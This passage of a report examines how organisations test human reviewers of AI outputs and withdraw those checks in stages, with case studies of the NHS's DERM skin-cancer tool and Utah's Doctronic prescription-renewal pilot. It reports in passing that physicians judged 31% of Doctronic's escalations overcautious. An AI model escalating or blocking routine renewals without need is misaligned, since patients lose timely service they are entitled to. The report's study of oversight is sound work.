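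This test can reveal a bad check, but passing it doesn't prove that a check is good. If reviewers had changed 2% of the outputs, they might have corrected every error, or they might have made 200 correct outputs wrong and left every error in place.

### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

The catch rate from a seeded test depends on which errors the tester plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most of the AI systems tested on reviewing scientific papers found more of the planted errors when the errors were more blatant. One reviewing tool found about half of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the faulty citations. A tester could have reported almost any catch rate between those two figures by changing the mix of errors.

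In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. The figures do not carry over to people, but human reviewers have the same difficulty with omissions. A test that contains only inserted mistakes will not show whether reviewers notice missing information.

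The most realistic errors to seed are ones that the same system made earlier, such as those found through audits or complaints. They are still a biased sample, because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

Ghanem proposes measuring the bias by dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's real errors by the checker's miss rate on errors that someone else planted. Suppose reviewers miss 25% of the planted errors, and an audit against better evidence then finds that they missed 50% of the real ones. The ratio is 2, so the test with planted errors understated the reviewers' real miss rate by half. A ratio of 1 would mean that the planted errors were about as hard to catch as the real ones.

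Finding enough real errors for this comparison takes a lot of auditing. If 2% of outputs are wrong, auditors have to examine about 3,000 to find 60 errors, and if 0.1% are wrong, about 60,000. Organisations use seeded errors because few of them can audit that many outputs. A reasonable compromise is to run the seeded test regularly, audit a smaller sample of real outputs once or twice a year, and distrust the seeded catch rate if the audit keeps finding errors of a kind that nobody planted.

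### What wears a check down

A check that passes its first test can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example after a long run without errors. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people gradually stop checking because nothing bad happens when they skip it. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that by June 2026 bank leaders were worrying about this in staff who check AI models that are usually right. Continuing to plant a few errors after the first test gives reviewers something to find, and promptly telling them what they missed shows them that checking matters.

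Workload often grows at the same time. A manager who sees reviewers approve nearly everything may conclude that they have time to spare and send them more work. Good reviewers of a good system and careless reviewers of a bad one would both approve nearly everything. The seeded catch rate can distinguish between them, so it is a better basis for setting the workload than the approval rate.

People's skills can also fade after they start using AI. The strongest evidence is the 2025 study of Polish endoscopists. In the three months after their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before when working without it. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

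Critics have good reasons to doubt that lost skill was the cause. The study compared the same clinics before and after, without a matching group of clinics that never used AI, so anything else that changed could have contributed. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients they examined without AI once it was available may have differed from those they had examined before. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they might lose the habit of searching carefully much sooner. In that case, a reminder or a few days of practice might restore the habit.

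An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are losing skill without settling that argument. Every few months, it can give them past cases with known answers, hide the machine's output, and compare their results with earlier rounds. Past cases are better than live ones because withholding AI help from doctors treating real patients could mean that some adenomas are missed. In the randomised trial described earlier, endoscopists found adenomas in more patients when they had that help.

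Finally, reviewers may hesitate to overrule a machine because they fear being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experiments in which mock jurors considered radiologists who had missed a serious condition. When the AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the case of a brain bleed and 78.7% in the case of a lung cancer. In both cases, jurors sided with the patient less often if the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

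Jurors in these cases saw only a warning that turned out to be right, not the many false alarms that the same radiologist might have dismissed correctly. A real jury might not see those either. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Mock juries may decide differently from real ones, and there are few legal precedents. But a radiologist who believes the results has a reason to order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm, even a plainly false one. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that such defensive medicine will raise costs and make patients anxious. It would also remove much of the benefit of having a radiologist check the alarms.

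In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law might make doctors more willing to use their own judgement, but one that protected them whenever they followed the AI could give them another reason to agree with it.

Hospitals can reduce the pressure themselves. Many would want a doctor who overrules the AI to write down why, since a reason recorded at the time may help in court. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must report each override may let an output stand if they believe they could not explain their reasons well. Asking for the same short note whether the doctor agrees or disagrees would keep the record without making agreement the easier choice. The note makes every check take longer, so a hospital should include that time when working out whether the check is worthwhile.

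## Withdrawing the check in stages

An organisation that has measured its system's errors and tested its reviewers may find that a check is no longer worth doing under the decision rule. Removing the check in stages lets the organisation find problems while people can still correct them.

### What each step gives up

People usually begin by approving every output before it takes effect. Next they review every output after it has taken effect, and later only a sample. In the last stage, nobody routinely reads the outputs, but someone monitors outcomes for the people affected.

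| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | What should bring back the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | None, because a new system starts here | |
| Later review of every output | Even the upper limit on the error rate is below the break-even point, and reviewers can still undo errors | A serious error that reviewers found too late |
| Review of a sample | The same result from more cases, and in each important group | More errors than a limit set in advance, a new version of the system, or a new kind of case |
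| Monitoring of outcomes | Outcomes for nearly everyone, including people the system cleared | Missing outcomes, or a rise in bad ones |

The risk of replacing prior approval with later review depends on how quickly an error does harm. A review the next morning is nearly as good as prior approval for a repeat prescription of blood pressure tablets, but it is too late for an injection that the patient has already had.

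Once reviewers move to checking a sample, they never see most errors. Suppose a service produces 2,000 outputs a month and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. Reviewers who read 5% of the outputs would see a serious error about once every ten months, and by then about 20 would have taken effect.

If no patient comes to harm during the approval stage, when doctors must approve every output, that may be because the doctors stopped the harmful ones. The evidence for moving to the next stage therefore has to come from the system's outputs as they were before review.

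Restoring a check should take less evidence than removing one. A single serious error can justify returning to the previous stage while staff investigate, even if it might have happened by chance. Restoring a check also requires people to do it, and a hospital that has moved all its reviewers to other jobs cannot bring back approval of every output within a week.

### DERM and suspected skin cancer

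Some NHS patients already leave the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer without a dermatologist looking at their case. An AI system made by Skin Analytics, Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), makes the decision. According to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies the image. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient receives the result with advice on what to watch for. If it flags possible cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, by contrast, a radiologist read every scan.

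Withdrawing the check is attractive because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer and England is short of dermatologists. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, about 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred urgently in 2023/24 did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway.

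In data that Skin Analytics collected from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, one of the most dangerous kinds. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but NICE notes that only 27,747, about a third, could be used to calculate sensitivity. Hospital services had assessed these lesions with a recent version of DERM, and their final outcome was known. That is still a large sample, but incomplete follow-up can hide missed cancers, particularly if people whom DERM cleared were less likely to have a final diagnosis.

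Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists.

| Comparison | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists reading images remotely | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent, and in the first the 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%. The second study used a single dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis for lesions that had not been biopsied. It also found low specificity, and a system that sends most harmless lesions to dermatologists saves them little time.

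### What a second reading buys

Hospitals can have a clinician check DERM's decisions, a step the NHS calls a second read. DERM costs £30 per referral, and a review by the company's own dermatologist adds £17. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone had a sensitivity of 95%, a second read could raise it to about 98%.

Suppose 10,000 lesions include 600 cancers and DERM's specificity is 42%, the figure in the company's economic model. DERM would discharge about 3,980 lesions, including 30 cancers. Having a dermatologist read only those discharges would cost about £68,000 and find 18 of the 30 cancers. That is roughly £3,800 per cancer found, which seems cheap for finding a cancer early.

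The larger drawback is that second readers also overturn discharges of patients who don't have cancer. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. At 40%, about 1,600 people in this example would return to the urgent queue, nearly all of them without cancer. Some might still need treatment for another skin condition, but the second read would undo much of the saving that led the hospital to buy DERM.

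NICE and NHS England want to keep the second read for people with black or brown skin. People with black skin made up 1% of participants in one of the two comparative studies and none in the other. The company's recent data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but the numbers were small. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. If 6% of the 27,747 usable lesions were cancers, and 0.5% of those cancers were in these groups, there would be about eight. Even if the system caught all eight, its true miss rate for such cancers could be as high as 31%, using the exact formula behind the rule of three.

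A second reader only partly solves the problem, because clinicians also find these cancers harder to recognise. Skin Analytics argues that people from these groups already wait longer because doctors more often put them on non-urgent lists. The second read may be the best protection available, but someone needs to measure whether it works for these patients. Clinical experts told NICE that studies should measure skin tone with an instrument instead of the usual six-point scale.

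### How NICE and NHS England differ

NICE's committee first recommended more research before the NHS used DERM. After objections, a resolution panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for weighing early benefits and risks. NICE now allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while hospitals and the company collect evidence, with regular monitoring of DERM's performance. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not confirm each year that this work is going to plan. The recommendations do not set a miss rate at which a hospital should bring back the second read for everyone.

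NHS England suggests that a hospital consider a second read at first and move to autonomous use once it has "local confidence" in how staff are using DERM. This is a sensible way to find out whether staff take good photographs and send results to the right people, but it cannot establish how many cancers DERM misses. A hospital that followed 1,000 lesions might see 60 cancers, and even if DERM caught them all, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Estimating that rate requires results from many hospitals.

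Clinical experts who advised NICE also worried that patients with inflammatory skin conditions might leave the urgent queue without a diagnosis and have to join the routine one, because DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion. Avoiding the urgent appointment would then save no dermatologist time. NICE has asked for evidence on both queues.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a similar withdrawal of human checks for repeat prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot, launched in January 2026, as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, Doctronic, during the pilot.

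A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle. Doctronic's system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. About 190 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes, but no controlled substances. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

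The state's contract requires checks for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", whatever drugs they take. The contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), but it was signed in October 2025. Medical Economics (2026) instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* repeated this.

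A rule of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 reviews, because the contract's drug list has at least nine broad classes. Spread over about 190 drugs, 250 patients come to little more than one per drug, although some patients renew several drugs.

For the next 1,000 patients, physicians must review every decision after the system has made it. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later described the second phase as a 10% sample, which does not match the contract.) The contract lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no thresholds for passing. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company running another renewal pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of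 the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the percentages, which the table converts to counts per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Share | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
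| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| System escalated the case to a physician | 28% | 280 |
| Physician thought the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician thought it overcautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

When the first physician did not agree to a renewal, they asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. About two-thirds of the time, the second physician thought the existing information was enough. The first may have been too cautious, or the second too relaxed. The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so the second opinion could only raise the score. A second review of the 91% that the first physician approved could have lowered it, but nobody did one.

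The 91% also falls short of the 98% that Legion's system must reach. The comparison shows that whether a system passes depends heavily on where the state sets the pass mark. It does not show that Doctronic's system is worse, because Legion's pilot may involve different drugs and a different definition of agreement.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician could both approve the renewal because neither knew about it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. That agreement is reassuring about the system's reasoning, but much less reassuring about whether the system and the reviewers were missing the same facts.

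### What 250 patients can reveal

A few hundred reviews are enough to expose common faults, such as misreading one label in 20, but far too few to rule out rare harm. The next table shows how likely a run of cases is to contain no serious error, assuming the cases are independent and reviewers recognise every such error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 250 cases | Chance of none in 1,250 cases |
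|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

By the rule of three, 250 clean cases are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. If the system recommends renewal for 72% of patients, the 250 include about 180 recommendations, and the limit rises to about 1.7%. If 12 of the patients took blood thinners, which are among the riskiest drugs, and all their renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%.

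About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. But a physician had to authorise every request, so the absence of incidents does not show what would have happened without that check.

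There was also little evidence before launch. Doctronic's proposal cited its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. That study tested the diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe.

### The state's case and the doctors' objections

Utah argues that its critics compare the system with a careful doctor, when many patients get less than that. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give certain emergency refills using only the dispensing record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines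 as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic can help only when patients miss medicine because their prescriptions are hard to renew, and the state does not yet have robust evidence that it does.

The office acknowledges in the memorandum that the system may lack important information from a patient's full electronic health record. That record may show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, while Surescripts may show only that a pharmacy dispensed the drug. The office also concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness. It still recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, because a requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help.

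The office reasoned that compulsory access to records would add little safety, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once the pilot ends this review, as it is intended to. The office also said that the drug list already left out the medicines most sensitive to recent test results. Yet the same memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and requiring current laboratory results for four others: two blood thinners, an anti-clotting drug and a diuretic.

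In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They said they had learned of it only after it went live, and that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) includes an example from the board's chair, Alan Smith, who was speaking in a personal capacity. A patient on a blood thinner may develop a stomach ulcer, which makes the drug dangerous even if it was safe six months ago.

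The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot, because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They said the system would have to show consistent safety before the next phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. This answers the board's concern about the first phase, but not about later phases.

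The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, concentrated on the later phases. It wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone are not enough evidence that the system is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems or works less well for some groups, and opposes autonomous renewals until such evidence exists. That standard is demanding, but these are the right things to measure. The board's broader claim that every renewal needs a clinician's judgement is harder to defend for a vitamin D supplement, which is also on the list.

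Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may find an unrelated problem during the visit. A count of wrong renewals would not include the harm from losing these visits. The contract preserves some of them by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but about a month later Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase. The state had started an independent review of the results and formed a working group with the board. The contract runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and can be extended once by up to a year. Meanwhile, the wider programme has grown. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) lists pilots by Legion,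 Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

### Which check is safer to remove

The evidence for DERM is much stronger because its sensitivity was measured on thousands of lesions with known outcomes, while Doctronic's main result is agreement with physicians the company chose. Utah could get comparable evidence by counting hospital admissions and stopped treatments among patients after their renewals, and among similar patients who renewed through a doctor. Doctronic's figures may also go out of date quickly. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and it hopes to add drugs to the list. Either change would be a reason to return to approving every output for the affected cases.

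Doctronic's errors are often easier to undo than DERM's. A missed melanoma can spread for months, and nothing in DERM's process prompts a second look unless the patient comes back. A Doctronic renewal lasts at most 90 days, and a physician who reviews it the next day can call the patient or the pharmacy. For a low-risk drug such as an antihistamine, reviewing every renewal after it is issued would be a reasonable next step if the independent review confirms the early results. For blood thinners, one day may be too long to wait, because a patient who is already bleeding needs help before the next dose.

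That patient has been told the lesion is benign, and so has a reason not to come back. The NHS could find many of the misses by matching the people DERM discharged against later cancer diagnoses. In Utah, the pharmacist is a useful extra safeguard, because the contract requires a label on every AI renewal and lets pharmacists send any of them to a physician. A pharmacist can also measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, which Doctronic's system cannot do (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026). But a busy pharmacist may not do so, and Doctronic has to report harm only if it finds out about it. A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never mention that Doctronic renewed the prescription.

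Removing DERM's second read saves the NHS money and dermatologists' time, and other patients may get appointments sooner. Skin Analytics gains if this persuades more hospitals to buy DERM, although it loses the £17 fee it receives when its own dermatologists do the second read. Doctronic has a more direct interest in removing the check. It charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), which leaves little to pay a physician for each one. Its terms of service also excluded liability for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, which would give Doctronic more reason to keep a check that prevents harm, because it could have to pay for that harm.

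Doctors have an interest too. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing laws, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from fear for jobs and income. The board's clinical objections could still be right, but doctors' interest is a reason not to let either the company or the profession decide alone when the review should end. Utah's independent reviewers and the data oversight group that NHS England plans for DERM could judge this better, as long as they have data on patients' outcomes and the power to bring the check back.
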